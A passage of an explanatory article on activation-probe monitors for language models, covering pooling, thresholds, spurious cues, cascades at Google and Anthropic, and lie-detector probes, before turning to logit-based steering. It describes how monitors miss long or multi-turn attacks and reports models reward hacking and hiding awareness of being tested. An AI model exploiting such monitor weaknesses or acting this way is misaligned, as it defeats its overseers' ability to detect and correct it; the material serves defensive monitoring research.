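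McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six ways of pooling. Attention did best, but only slightly better than mean pooling and a softmax version in which one vector supplies both the scores and the weights. Using only the last token did consistently badly. Taking the highest-scoring token did fairly well on one set of medical dialogues, possibly because a few specific words decided those cases, but it did worse elsewhere.

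Attention can also go to the wrong words. One of McKenzie and colleagues' test prompts mentioned a signal jammer, and v gave the word "jammer" a high score. But q put the most weight on "research" and "purposes", so the probe rated the whole prompt as low-stakes. Mean pooling instead weights every token equally, so a 20-token mention of the lawsuit makes up only 1% of the average in a 2,000-token conversation. The next section covers this problem.

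### Setting the threshold

A score of 0.5 is a poor default threshold for flagging messages, because probe scores are usually not accurate probabilities for live traffic. Engineers tend to train probes on roughly equal numbers of real and harmless cases, but in use real cases may be one in a thousand. McKenzie and colleagues' probes also tended to give scores that were too low for the labels.

A better method is to start from the false positive rate the company can tolerate. For a 1% rate, engineers score a fresh set of harmless messages from live traffic and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. The set needs to be large. With 1,000 messages, the threshold depends on the ten highest scores, and the true false positive rate could easily be anywhere from 0.5% to 1.8%. With 10,000 messages, the range narrows to about 0.8% to 1.2%.

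The engineers then measure recall at that threshold on a new set of messages. If they try several thresholds or layers on this final test set and keep the best, they will overestimate how well the monitor works.

### Checking that the probe learned the target

Suppose the supplier takes its lawsuit messages from a legal-complaints inbox and its other messages from website chats. The emails are long and begin "Dear Sir or Madam". A probe could reach 99% accuracy by detecting formal emails instead of lawsuits, and testing it on more messages from the same two sources would not reveal the problem.

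*Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) shows how a probe's accuracy can mislead. The researchers trained a probe to tell whether Qwen3-14B was working on a deductive, inductive or abductive reasoning problem, and it was 100% accurate. But the 250 problems of each kind came from a different benchmark, and the three benchmarks differed in vocabulary, question format and, in one case, the number of answer options. The researchers then used regression to remove the parts of the hidden states that could be predicted from the problem's source, the number of options and the length of the model's response. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

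Sahoo and colleagues conclude that the probe had detected only the format, which is more than the subtraction alone can show. Each kind of reasoning came from exactly one source, so subtracting the effect of the source would also have removed any real difference in reasoning. A separate experiment gives their conclusion some support, because pushing the hidden states along the direction between two kinds of problem affected the model's answers no more than random pushes did. Settling the question would require examples of each kind of reasoning in several formats.

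A common check, shuffling the labels, doesn't catch this kind of error. Engineers assign the labels at random, retrain the probe and test it on held-out examples. If it still beats guessing, something is wrong with the test, such as duplicates in both the training and held-out sets. *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?* (2026) notes that some popular probes had achieved high accuracy even on meaningless labels. Sahoo and colleagues' probe easily passed a shuffling test. Shuffling breaks the labels' link to both the surface cue and the target, so accuracy falls to chance whichever one the probe had learned.

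Another control is to train the same probe on a copy of the model with random weights. Benito-Rodriguez and colleagues did this for their genre probes and treated the real model's better results as evidence against spurious correlations. However, a random network's hidden states still depend on the words in the text. Beating this control shows that the model's training helped, but the probe may still be using the wrong cue. Their results also depended heavily on the data. The best F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.98 on model-generated text in five genres and 0.71 on real web pages in eight categories.

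A text-only baseline is more informative. Engineers train a classifier on the words alone and compare its accuracy with the probe's. If the two are equal, either the target is visible in the words, in which case the supplier can use the simpler classifier, or the dataset contains a superficial cue that reveals the label. If the probe does much better, it is using information the baseline can't use. *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026) found that a text-only method mostly picked out length and shared vocabulary, while the model's hidden states separated qualities such as formality and sarcasm. However, a probe can also beat a word-counting baseline by learning a subtler superficial cue, such as sentence structure.

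The supplier can test for the cue directly with matched pairs. It could rewrite each lawsuit email as a refund email of the same length and tone, and check that the probe's score drops. It could also turn website chats into lawsuit messages and check that the score rises. In one experiment, Hai and Li deliberately correlated gender labels with one type of sentence in the training data, then tested on data without that link. AUC fell from 0.699 to 0.615, although some intermediate results were noisy.

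### A probe for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues cover almost the whole procedure in their study and test the finished probe on text quite unlike its training data. They monitored Llama-3.3-70B and defined an interaction as high-stakes if the model's output could have substantial real-world consequences, such as when someone asks a chatbot for medical or investment advice.

GPT-4o generated all of the training data. It first invented pairs of situations, such as a teacher who discovers that a chemical plant is dumping waste in the sea, and a teacher whose pupils have lost interest in composting. It then wrote messages that a person in each situation might send, varying the tone, length, style and language. The researchers had tried asking for messages directly, but those messages relied too much on telltale words. GPT-4o also rated each message from 1 to 10 for stakes, and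 the researchers dropped every message that scored between 4 and 7. They removed others containing the most revealing words, which they found with a classifier that only counts words. About 8,000 messages remained.

The researchers used cross-validation on this data to choose layer 31 of 80. They then tested the probe on six datasets, five real and one synthetic. GPT-4o labelled these too, and they again removed ambiguous cases and kept equal numbers of high-stakes and low-stakes examples.

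| Test set | Contents | Examples | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic HH-RLHF | Conversations, many with harmful requests | 2,984 | 276 |
| Aya Redteaming | Prompts meant to provoke harmful replies | 1,513 | 23 |
| ToolACE (synthetic) | Conversations in which a model uses software tools | 734 | 804 |
| MT Samples | Medical reports | 604 | 785 |
| Mental Health | Social media posts | 540 | 170 |
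| MTS Dialog | Conversations between doctors and patients | 86 | 328 |

The probe's mean AUROC was about 0.91 on these datasets, compared with more than 0.99 on synthetic messages like those it was trained on. It also worked on smaller models, with a mean AUROC of 0.913 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 for Llama-3.1-8B.

McKenzie and colleagues compared the probe with language models that classified the same text, some prompted and some fine-tuned on the synthetic messages. By AUROC, the probe beat all the models with 1 billion weights, the prompted models with 8 and 12 billion, and a fine-tuned Gemma with 12 billion. A fine-tuned Llama with 8 billion weights and the larger prompted models tended to do better. The paper gives 0.929 for a prompted Llama-3.3-70B in one place and 0.970 in another, so it isn't clear how far behind the probe was. The probe needed about a millionth of the computation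 if the hidden states were already available.

The probe did worse at a low false positive rate. At 1%, its recall was 43%, against 55% for the prompted Llama-3.3-70B, the best language model. The prompted 8-billion-weight Llama also had higher recall than the probe at this rate, despite having a lower AUROC.

In a summary of the paper, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that adding 32 labelled examples from the target setting raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and that adding 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than any of the language models scored. They could run this test only on the four datasets with examples to spare, and they didn't give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples, which might have helped those models just as much. Still, a company could label 256 conversations in a day or two.

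Some of the probe's mistakes came from surface cues that the filtering had missed. It flagged a harmless question about collecting a food delivery through an emergency exit, and stopped flagging it when the researchers deleted "emergency". It also failed to flag a prompt in favour of "responsible money laundering". But a classifier trained on word frequencies did far worse on the test sets, so the probe had learned more than vocabulary.

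Other mistakes came from missing context. In the mental health data, the probe wrongly flagged very short posts such as "What's the schedule?" In the tool-use data, it missed cases where a routine request mattered because of who was asking, such as when a company that trades in real time asked for a stock price.

Since GPT-4o labelled both the training and the test data, the probe may have learned GPT-4o's criteria for high stakes. To check this, the researchers labelled 20 examples from each test set themselves. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 87% of the time and each other's 78% of the time, so GPT-4o's labels were at least no more unusual than a person's. Agreement was lowest on Aya Redteaming, where many prompts depend on cultural knowledge.

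### How many flags would be right

Half of the examples in those test sets were high-stakes. At 43% recall and a 1% false positive rate, a balanced set of 1,000 conversations would produce 215 correct flags and 5 false ones, so 98% of the flags would be right. With 1,000 real cases in a million conversations, as in the earlier lawsuit example, the same rates give very different results:

| | Probe | Prompted 70B model |
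|---|---|---|
| Real cases caught | 430 | 550 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 9,990 |
| Total flags | 10,420 | 10,540 |
| Share of flags that are right | 4.1% | 5.2% |

The probe would miss 570 real cases. Switching to the 70B model would catch 120 more cases but hardly reduce the share of false alarms. If real cases were ten times as common, about 30% of the same probe's flags would be right.

For half of the probe's flags to be right at the original rate of harmful conversations, with recall still at 43%, it could wrongly flag only about one harmless conversation in 2,300. The actual false positive rate could also be higher than 1%, because live traffic includes the ambiguous conversations that the researchers removed from their tests. A company shouldn't block users or close accounts because of these flags, but it could send the flagged conversations to a more expensive model for a second check.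 That model would have to read only about 1% of the traffic.

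## Making a monitor hold on inputs unlike its training data

McKenzie and colleagues tested their high-stakes probe on datasets whose texts averaged at most 804 tokens. Users of a deployed assistant may send much longer inputs. Google's Gemini accepts about a million tokens, enough for several code repositories, and a harmful request could be anywhere in that text. Engineers seldom train probes on inputs that long, because the stored hidden states don't fit in memory.

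*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind handled this problem for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A simple probe trained on short prompts missed 99% of the attacks hidden in long ones. Changing how the probe combined its token scores cut the miss rate to about 3%, without any long training examples. Attacks that unfold over several turns remained much harder to catch.

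### A probe for cyberattack requests

The target was cyber misuse, meaning requests for help with attacking computer systems. Such misuse is hard to detect because security professionals ask similar questions for good reasons. A student may ask how a famous data breach worked, and someone may ask for the weak points in a piece of code in order to fix them.

The training set had about 3,200 prompts, of which 1,928 were short attacks, 1,206 were harmless and only 41 were attacks spread over several turns. The probes read one layer halfway through the model. Kramár and colleagues trained each probe design 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version with the lowest error on a separate validation set.

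Every test set differed from the training data. The ordinary harmless prompts were coding requests from a different Google product. The researchers made the long inputs by adding code from public repositories to a short request until the prompt was close to Gemini's length limit. They placed harmful requests at the beginning, at the end or just before the last repository. The multi-turn attacks began with harmless messages and became malicious over several turns. The matching harmless conversations discussed security similarly but never became malicious.

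The researchers compared methods by a weighted average of their error rates. The false alarm rate on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as the rate of missed attacks, because attacks are rare and a monitor that often interrupts ordinary users is unusable. The false alarm rate on harmless security questions had the lowest weight, one twenty-fifth of that for ordinary traffic.

### Why averages fail on long inputs

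Under mean pooling, a harmful passage counts for less as the text around it grows. Suppose 50 tokens of an attack score +6 each, every other token scores −1, and the probe flags anything above 0. In a 100-token input, the average is

(50 × 6 − 50 × 1) / 100 = +2.5

and the probe flags it. In a 10,000-token input with the same 50 harmful tokens, the average is

(50 × 6 − 9,950 × 1) / 10,000 ≈ −0.97

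and the attack passes. The verdict changes at 350 tokens, where the two groups cancel out. Lowering the threshold to −0.98 would catch the long attack, but the probe would then flag any short message with even one mildly suspicious word.

Attention-weighted pooling delays this but doesn't prevent it. If the probe has learned to give each harmful token e⁵, or about 148, times the weight of an ordinary one, the 50 harmful tokens get 99% of the total weight in the 100-token input and 43% in the 10,000-token one, and both inputs score above 0. At 900,000 tokens, there are so many ordinary tokens that the harmful tokens' share falls to 0.8% and the score to about −0.94.

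### Taking the highest score instead

The remedies all look for the most suspicious part of the input and disregard the rest. One is an exponential moving average, which mixes each token's score s with the running value from the token before:

E_j = α s_j + (1 − α) E_{j−1}

The final score is the highest value of E in the input. Kramár and colleagues set α to 0.5. In the example above, E stays near −1 until the attack begins, rises to 2.5 at the first harmful token and 4.25 at the second, and then approaches 6. These values are the same whether the input has 100 tokens or a million.

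MultiMax, one of the study's new designs, drops the averaging altogether. A small trained network first converts each hidden state to a shorter vector y. Several heads, each with its own trained vector v, then score every token, and the probe adds up each head's highest score:

score = Σ_h max_j (v_h · y_j)

Taking a maximum makes false alarms more likely on long inputs, because every extra token is another chance for one. If a harmless token has a 1 in 100,000 chance of scoring above the threshold, and the tokens are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 10,000 positions is

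1 − (1 − 0.00001)^10,000 ≈ 9.5%

At 900,000 positions the rate is over 99.9%. Real tokens aren't independent, since neighbouring ones tend to score alike, so the actual rates would be lower, but they would still rise with length.

The design that Kramár and colleagues selected for further tests is a compromise. It computes an attention-weighted average within every window of ten consecutive tokens and takes the highest of these averages. For the window ending at token t, a single head computes

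r_t = Σ a_j s_j / Σ a_j, where a_j = exp(q · y_j) and j runs from t − 9 to t

and its score is the highest r_t. Suppose one stray token scores +6 and those around it score −1. With equal weights, the window's average is (6 − 9)/10 = −0.3, so the probe doesn't flag it. The moving average with α at 0.5 would reach 2.5 and raise a false alarm. A real attack lasting ten tokens or more fills a whole window and scores the full +6.

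The results on long inputs follow this pattern. AlphaEvolve, in the table below, is a Google system that uses a language model to rewrite a program repeatedly and keeps the versions that score best.

| Method | Long attacks missed | Long harmless inputs flagged | Weighted error, all tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 99.1% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Linear probe, moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 8.63% |
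| MultiMax | 0.4% | 7.8% | 5.35% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.1% | 38.14% |
| Rolling windows (selected) | 3.0% | 1.2% | 2.64% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 4.8% | 1.7% | 2.53% |
| Attention probe trained on long inputs | 1.3% | 1.2% | 2.38% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 55.4% | 0.2% | 3.71% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.4% | 0.2% | 2.21% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.1% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

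Training also affects how often the probe flags harmless inputs. When Kramár and colleagues trained a probe with attention pooling and switched to maximums only when using it, it flagged 44% of the long harmless inputs, compared with 7.8% for a probe trained with maximums from the start. An occasional high score on a harmless token has little effect on an average, so training on averages does little to prevent such scores.

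The attention probe trained on long inputs had the lowest weighted error of any probe, so its design can handle long inputs if it is trained on them. But that training took 22 times the resources of training on short prompts. The rolling-window probe had nearly as low an error when trained only on short prompts. On 12 public datasets where the training and test examples came from the same source, the ordinary attention probe tied for the best result, so a company whose inputs are all short may have no reason to change it.

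AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs, starting from an attention probe, and also arrived at using maximums. Its best design takes both the highest and the lowest value across the input. The search scored its candidates partly on long inputs, while the researchers' own designs were trained without them, so the result may slightly overstate how well AlphaEvolve's design handles long inputs. The design's overall error was statistically indistinguishable from that of the rolling-window probe.

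Prompted Flash and Pro had lower errors than one version of the rolling-window probe, at 2.50%, by Kramár and colleagues' own figures, although they write that this version outperformed all the language models. The order depends on the weighting. Under an earlier weighting, in which missed attacks counted for a fifth as much, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, Pro 0.94% and Flash 1.32%. Engineers can reset a probe's threshold when priorities change, whereas the prompted models gave only a yes or no. Under the earlier weighting, the probe had a lower false alarm rate but missed 17% of short attacks, about twice as many as under the other weighting.

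### Conversations and harmless security questions

Changing the pooling helped less when the difference from the training data was something other than length.

| Method | Short attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged | Harmless security questions flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, mean | 13.7% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 11.4% | 8.2% |
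| Linear probe, moving average | 11.4% | 5.4% | 1.0% | 16.8% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 10.1% | 3.3% |
| Rolling windows (selected) | 8.6% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 6.7% | 11.5% |
| Design found by AlphaEvolve | 9.7% | 32.1% | 0.1% | 5.4% | 6.6% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16.0% | 20.9% | 0.2% | 6.7% | 13.1% |
| Prompted Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 14.1% | 19.7% |

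The selected probe missed the same share of short attacks as prompted Flash and wrongly flagged fewer than half as many harmless security questions, but it missed about twice as many multi-turn attacks. The moving-average probe caught nearly all the multi-turn attacks, but it also flagged most of the harmless conversations.

In these conversations, every ten-token window may look harmless, because the harm comes from how the messages fit together. A probe could in principle detect this harm, since a hidden state can contain information from earlier turns, but 41 training examples may be too few to learn it from. Kramár and colleagues conclude that a monitor needs both a suitable design and varied training data.

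Small differences in the last column mean little. The figures there are all multiples of 1/61, which suggests that the set had only 61 conversations, so one conversation would change the result by 1.6 percentage points.

### Passing uncertain cases to a larger model

At the selected probe's false positive rate of 0.7%, a million ordinary requests would produce 7,000 false alarms. A cascade reduces these by having a more expensive model check some of the probe's verdicts. Kramár and colleagues use two thresholds, τ₁ and τ₂:

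- if the probe's score is at or below τ₁, treat the input as harmless;
- if it is at or above τ₂, treat the input as an attack;
- if it is in between, ask the language model and use its answer.

With thresholds of −2 and 5, for example, an input scoring −4 passes, one scoring 7 triggers a flag, and one scoring 1 goes to Flash.

To choose the thresholds, engineers can sort the validation examples by probe score and start by sending all of them to the language model. They then move examples to the probe from either end of the list, at each step choosing the end that adds less error per call saved. Some steps lower the error because the probe is occasionally right where the language model is wrong, so a cascade can be more accurate than either of its parts.

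The best cascade of probe and Flash had a lower error than Flash's 2.04% at about a fiftieth of the cost. The researchers don't give the exact error, and the uncertainty ranges overlap widely, so the saving is much better established than the gain in accuracy. They also compared thresholds on the test data, which tends to favour the cascade a little, although they don't regard this as a problem.

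The main results put the share of inputs sent to Flash at 8%, but an appendix puts it at about 3% for the same cascade. If all inputs were equally long, a fiftieth of the cost would mean sending 2% of them, which is closer to the lower figure. Flash was a better second stage than the larger Pro at every level of spending. Past a certain point, sending more cases to either model made the results worse.

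A second stage can't catch an attack that the probe scores below τ₁, because the language model never receives it. The mean-pooled probe would therefore be a poor first stage for long inputs. A first stage can raise many false alarms, as long as they stay within the second model's budget, but it must miss very few attacks.

### Anthropic's cascade

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes a similar system for Claude. It guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and it reads Claude's reply as well as the user's message. A linear probe scores each token while Claude is writing. If the score passes a threshold, a specially fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

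final score = 0.55 × probe + 0.45 × classifier

Unlike the Gemini cascade, this one never classifies an exchange as harmful on the probe's score alone. It also keeps using that score after the second model has read the text. In Anthropic's tests, combining a probe with a text classifier helped more than combining two text classifiers, because two text classifiers were more likely to make the same mistakes.

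Scoring a reply as it is generated makes training harder. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Suppose two replies begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one then gives dangerous instructions. The label for that paragraph is "harmful" in one example and "harmless" in the other, so ordinary training would push its score towards 50%.

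Anthropic's solution has two parts. During training, the probe averages its raw scores over the latest 16 tokens, so that a single odd token can't trigger a flag. Each position's loss then gets a weight that depends on this smoothed score z:

w_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_u exp(z_u)

A position scoring +4 gets e⁷, or about 1,100, times the weight of one scoring −3. In the harmful reply, the opening paragraph can score low with almost no penalty, as long as a later passage scores high. In the harmless reply, a single passage that wrongly scores high gets most of the weight and a large penalty. Using both parts worked better than using either alone. In live use, an exponential moving average replaces the 16-token average because it requires storing only one number.

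This probe reads every layer, and its performance fell when the researchers gave it fewer. Kramár and colleagues used only one layer and didn't test reading all of them. Reading every layer adds little computation when the probe runs, but it multiplies the hidden states that engineers have to store or recompute for training.

Anthropic ran the system on live traffic for Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025, without letting it act on its verdicts. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, and the system would have refused 0.05% of all traffic. Some of those requests may have been dangerous, so the refusal rate isn't a false positive rate.

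| System | Computation, relative to the previous generation | Share of live traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Previous generation, separate classifiers for messages and replies | 100% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both | 150% | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe first, larger classifier second | 3.5% | 0.050% |

Computation fell by a factor of about 40 from the second row to the last, but only part of that comes from the cascade. Switching to a newer, more efficient classifier cut computation about threefold. Adding a small classifier as the first stage cut it by less than another factor of two, because that classifier still had to process everything and accounted for about 77% of the remaining computation. Replacing the small classifier with a probe cut the total another eightfold.

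The fall in refusals is smaller than it first appears. *Constitutional Classifiers++* compares its refusal rate of 0.05% with 0.38% for the original system, but the 0.38% comes from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which measured the increase in refusals on 5,000 conversations. That paper also reported 23.7% more computation. In the newer study's own comparison, the previous generation had a refusal rate of 0.073%, and the final system refused slightly more often than the cascade without a probe.

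In both companies' results, a second model read between 3% and 8% of inputs. The Gemini figures come from prepared test sets and Anthropic's from live traffic, so comparing them doesn't show which design is better. Deliberate attacks remain an unsolved problem for monitors built from either probes or language models.

### Evidence that probes work on new data

Goodfire reports far broader generalisation from probes for reward hacking, in which a model exploits the way a task is scored instead of doing the task, for example by copying a memorised answer. Its researchers got a direction by subtracting the average hidden state of one group of simple synthetic code examples from that of another. They report that probes based on this direction still work on models carrying out long tasks, far outside the probes' training data, and catch cases that a language model misses when it reads the written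 reasoning.

To check what the direction represents, Goodfire searched internet text for the passages that matched it most strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests rather than in ordinary use. Another was about a program that hid information in an image to cheat at reconstructing it later. Neither resembles the training examples on the surface, which is good evidence that the direction has to do with cheating in general. But the search doesn't measure how often harmless text scores just as high, because it selected only the passages with the highest scores.

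The setting was also favourable because reward hacking was common. Goodfire found it in 50% to 96% of attempts across three open models and three sets of tasks. If half the attempts were real cases, a monitor with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate would be right in 89% of its flags. The same monitor would be right in less than 1% of its flags if only one attempt in a thousand were a real case.

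*Legible Failures* (2026) gives more modest evidence from a controlled test. Its probe detects when a model has mixed up which item in a prompt goes with which. After training it, the researchers changed the prompts' vocabulary, surrounding prose or number of competing items. The probe predicted errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models under each change, and in five of six when two changes were combined. But each change affected a known part of an artificial prompt, whereas live traffic changes in many ways at once.

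### How a probe fails on new data

*False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reports very different results from the same kind of test. The researchers trained probes on seven models to separate harmful requests from harmless ones. The probes were more than 98% accurate on held-out examples from the same sources, but on two unfamiliar collections of harmful requests, HarmBench and AdvBench, the best probe caught 43% and the worst caught none. Probes were no more reliable on larger models. One on the 70-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 caught less than 1% of either collection when its harmful training examples came from a set called ForbiddenQuestions.

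Wang and colleagues traced the failure to the probes' reliance on two shortcuts, the phrasing of harmful requests and alarming vocabulary. To test the first, they had GPT-4o replace only the harmful part of each request, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still classified between 63% and 92% of these harmless requests as harmful. After GPT-4o rephrased the harmless requests, the probes classified at least 83% of them correctly. On safe questions with alarming words, such as how to kill a Python process, false alarm rates were between 40% and 80%.

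These probes had some avoidable weaknesses. They read only the last token, which McKenzie and colleagues found to be a poor choice, and each got its examples of harm from a single collection. The tests also used one fixed threshold. If all scores drop on new data, a probe can miss every harmful request even though it still ranks them above harmless ones. Resetting the threshold using a few new examples would recover some of the loss. But resetting it wouldn't help with the bread recipes, because the probe had learned to flag their wording.

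Monitors also fail, though less drastically, on data closely related to their training data. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one set of mathematics problems had an AUROC of 0.630 on another. Describing each hidden state by its relation to a fixed set of reference examples raised the score to 0.753. The technique made no real difference for probes that flag harmful conversations, which averaged 0.779 with it and 0.783 without.

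### Lie detectors as a test case

Much of the evidence on why this happens comes from lie detection. Engineers usually make the training data by having a model give the same statement twice, once when told to be honest and once when told to deceive. *The Geometry of Lies* (2026) lists cues that lie-detection probes have detected instead of lying, including negation, writing style, how probable the text is, and subject matter that involves deception. If one of these cues has the opposite relation to lying in new data, the probe's labels can flip, so that it flags the honest answers.

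von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, built tests in which the cue and the truth point in opposite directions. In one, the model gets the question "What is 7 + 6?" and an instruction to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the formatting rule, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that has learned to detect disobedience flags the correct answer. Another test uses examples that make false answers more probable than true ones, and another gives the model a character who privately believes something false.

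All eight earlier probes failed at least one of these tests. Many also failed on a collection of 8,916 responses in which models played characters such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. In the study, a statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model says as an ordinary assistant, even when it suits the character. The objection that acting isn't lying is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the arithmetic failures.

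von Klinski and colleagues then trained another linear probe on elementary facts, and added examples in which the answer conflicted with an instruction. It passed all three tests and separated true from false answers best when models were playing characters. All the probes they compared were linear, so the main difference was in the training examples. Pooling can stop a long input from drowning out a signal, but if the probe has learned the wrong signal, only different data will correct it.

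Tests on new subjects can miss the problem. In *Rift* (2026), a lie-detection probe trained on history questions had a perfect AUC on geography and science. But every lie came from the same role-play prompt and every honest answer from a short, direct question, so the probe may only have detected the prompt. The electricity supplier's legal-complaints inbox would cause the same problem, even in a test on messages from a new region. The supplier would learn more by keeping one entire source out of the training data and testing on it.

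A single probe may also be too broad. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) found that their best general-purpose deception probe raised AUC by 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type of deception raised it by 0.108. They chose these probes after seeing the results, so the larger figure is an upper limit. Experiments on synthetic data suggest that a company could get close to it if it knew the type of deception in advance. They recommend that organisations decide which threats they face and train a probe for each.

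### Anthropic's view of internal monitors

Companies have a growing reason to put up with these difficulties. Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that monitors that read only a model's text may become less effective, because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra was less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Lindsey's team at Anthropic now puts more of its effort into monitors that inspect hidden states.

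Some of these translate hidden states into sentences, where a probe gives only a single score. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a model together. One describes a hidden state in text, and the other tries to rebuild the hidden state from that text alone. If the rebuilt state is close to the original, the text must have carried much of the information. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases in which the model apparently believed it was being tested but didn't say so.

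A description doesn't need labelled examples of a particular harm, so it could reveal a problem that nobody had trained a probe to find. But the training rewards accurate rebuilding and doesn't directly reward truthful or readable descriptions. Lindsey writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors of hidden states, which suggests that Anthropic doesn't regard them as finished. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) warns that how well many monitoring techniques work, and where they fail, is poorly understood.

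## Steering by adjusting next-token probabilities

A monitor can flag a reply that is rude or is about the lawsuit, but the electricity supplier would rather the model didn't write it. One way to prevent such replies is to adjust the frozen model's logits each time it generates a token, using a second language model, a classifier or a table of word statistics.

### Adding a second model's logits

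In *Auxiliary Tuning and its Application to Conditional Text Generation*, Zeldes, Padnos and colleagues (2020) train a second model, which can be smaller than the frozen one, and add the two sets of logits:

P(next token) = softmax(frozen logits + auxiliary logits)

The auxiliary model receives the text so far and an extra input describing the desired text, such as a topic or keyword. Training compares the combined probabilities with the actual next token in example texts and updates only the auxiliary model. Because the frozen model already gives high logits to fluent continuations, the auxiliary model only has to learn how to adjust those logits. Unlike training a soft prompt, this doesn't require passing the gradient through the frozen model.

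Suppose the supplier has trained an auxiliary model on polite replies. The reply so far is "We will look into your", and only three tokens can follow.

| Token | Frozen logit | Probability | Adjustment | New logit | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| concern | 2 | 0.47 | +1 | 3 | 0.84 |
| complaint | 2 | 0.47 | −1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| bill | 0 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 | 0.04 |

The logit of "bill" doesn't change, but its probability falls because "concern" now takes a larger share of the total.

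Zeldes and colleagues tested the method by asking for text that contained a given keyword. Their combined model included the keyword about as often as a model trained from scratch for the task, and it wrote fluently much earlier in training. They didn't compare it with fine-tuning an existing model, which most developers would do instead.

The effect of logit adjustments may also fade less than a prompt's over a long text. In *Controllable Text Generation with Residual Memory Transformer*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2024) added the logits of a three-layer network to those of GPT-2 Large. The combined model used 93.1% of the words it was told to include when writing a single sentence from scratch, and 91.8% when continuing a longer passage. GPT-3.5, prompted with a written instruction, dropped from 90.2% to 82.2%. People found GPT-3.5's continuations more fluent, as expected of a much larger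 model. The small network also reads GPT-2's last hidden states, so it needs more access to the model than the basic method does.

### Reweighting tokens with a classifier

The other basic design uses a classifier that estimates how likely the text is to have the wanted attribute, a, if a particular token x comes next. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each token on condition that the text has the attribute:

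P(x | text, a) = P(x | text) × P(a | text, x) / P(a | text)

The frozen model supplies the first term on the right and the classifier supplies the second. The denominator is the same for every token, so the software can leave it out and rescale the results to add up to 1. In terms of logits, with a strength setting ω, the rule becomes

new logit = frozen logit + ω × log P(a | text, x)

At ω = 1 this is exactly Bayes' rule. If a politeness classifier gives "concern" 0.33, "complaint" 0.044 and "bill" 0.12, the logarithms are about −1.1, −3.1 and −2.1. Adding 2.1 to all three doesn't change the softmax output, and gives the +1, −1 and 0 in the earlier table.

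The classifier has to classify unfinished text. In *FUDGE*, Yang and Klein (2021) take labeled texts, cut each one off at every point, and train the classifier to predict the finished text's label from the fragment. It therefore learns which openings tend to lead to the attribute. In one test, GPT-2 Medium had to complete Shakespeare's couplets with a ten-syllable line that rhymed and ended the sentence. With three syllables left and "fear" to rhyme, it wrote "pretty clear" instead of going straight to "clear", which put the rhyme on the tenth syllable.

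The guided model met all the requirements in 44% of its couplets, compared with 21% for a fine-tuned copy and none for the unguided model. Shakespeare's lines passed 45% of the time, which shows how narrow the automatic check was. Guidance also made the text less natural. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly another language model predicts the text, rose from 44 to 71.

Running a classifier on every candidate token is slow. With a vocabulary of 20,000 tokens, it would take 20,000 runs for each token of the reply, so Yang and Klein score only the 200 tokens that the frozen model ranks highest. *GeDi* (Krause, Gotmare and colleagues, 2020) uses only two runs for each token of the reply. It trains a small language model to write in either of two ways, such as politely or rudely, depending on a label at the start. Running this model once with each label gives two probabilities for every token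 in the vocabulary. If "concern" has a probability of 0.06 under the polite label and 0.02 under the rude one, and the text so far fits both equally well, the chance that the text with "concern" added is polite is 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.02), or 75%.

This comparison also removes some of the effects of the guide's training data. A guide trained on film reviews might give "film" a probability of 0.05 under both labels, so the comparison gives each label 50% and favours neither. Krause and colleagues tested such a guide on the openings of book chapters. People rated the unguided GPT-2 XL at 3.18 out of 5 for positive tone. Positive guidance raised this to 3.65 and negative guidance lowered it to 1.98, while the text read about as much like a book as before. When the guide wrote the continuations itself, with the positive label, 61% resembled film reviews. The guide could therefore steer a kind of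 text outside its training data, although it couldn't write it well.

### How strength affects fluency

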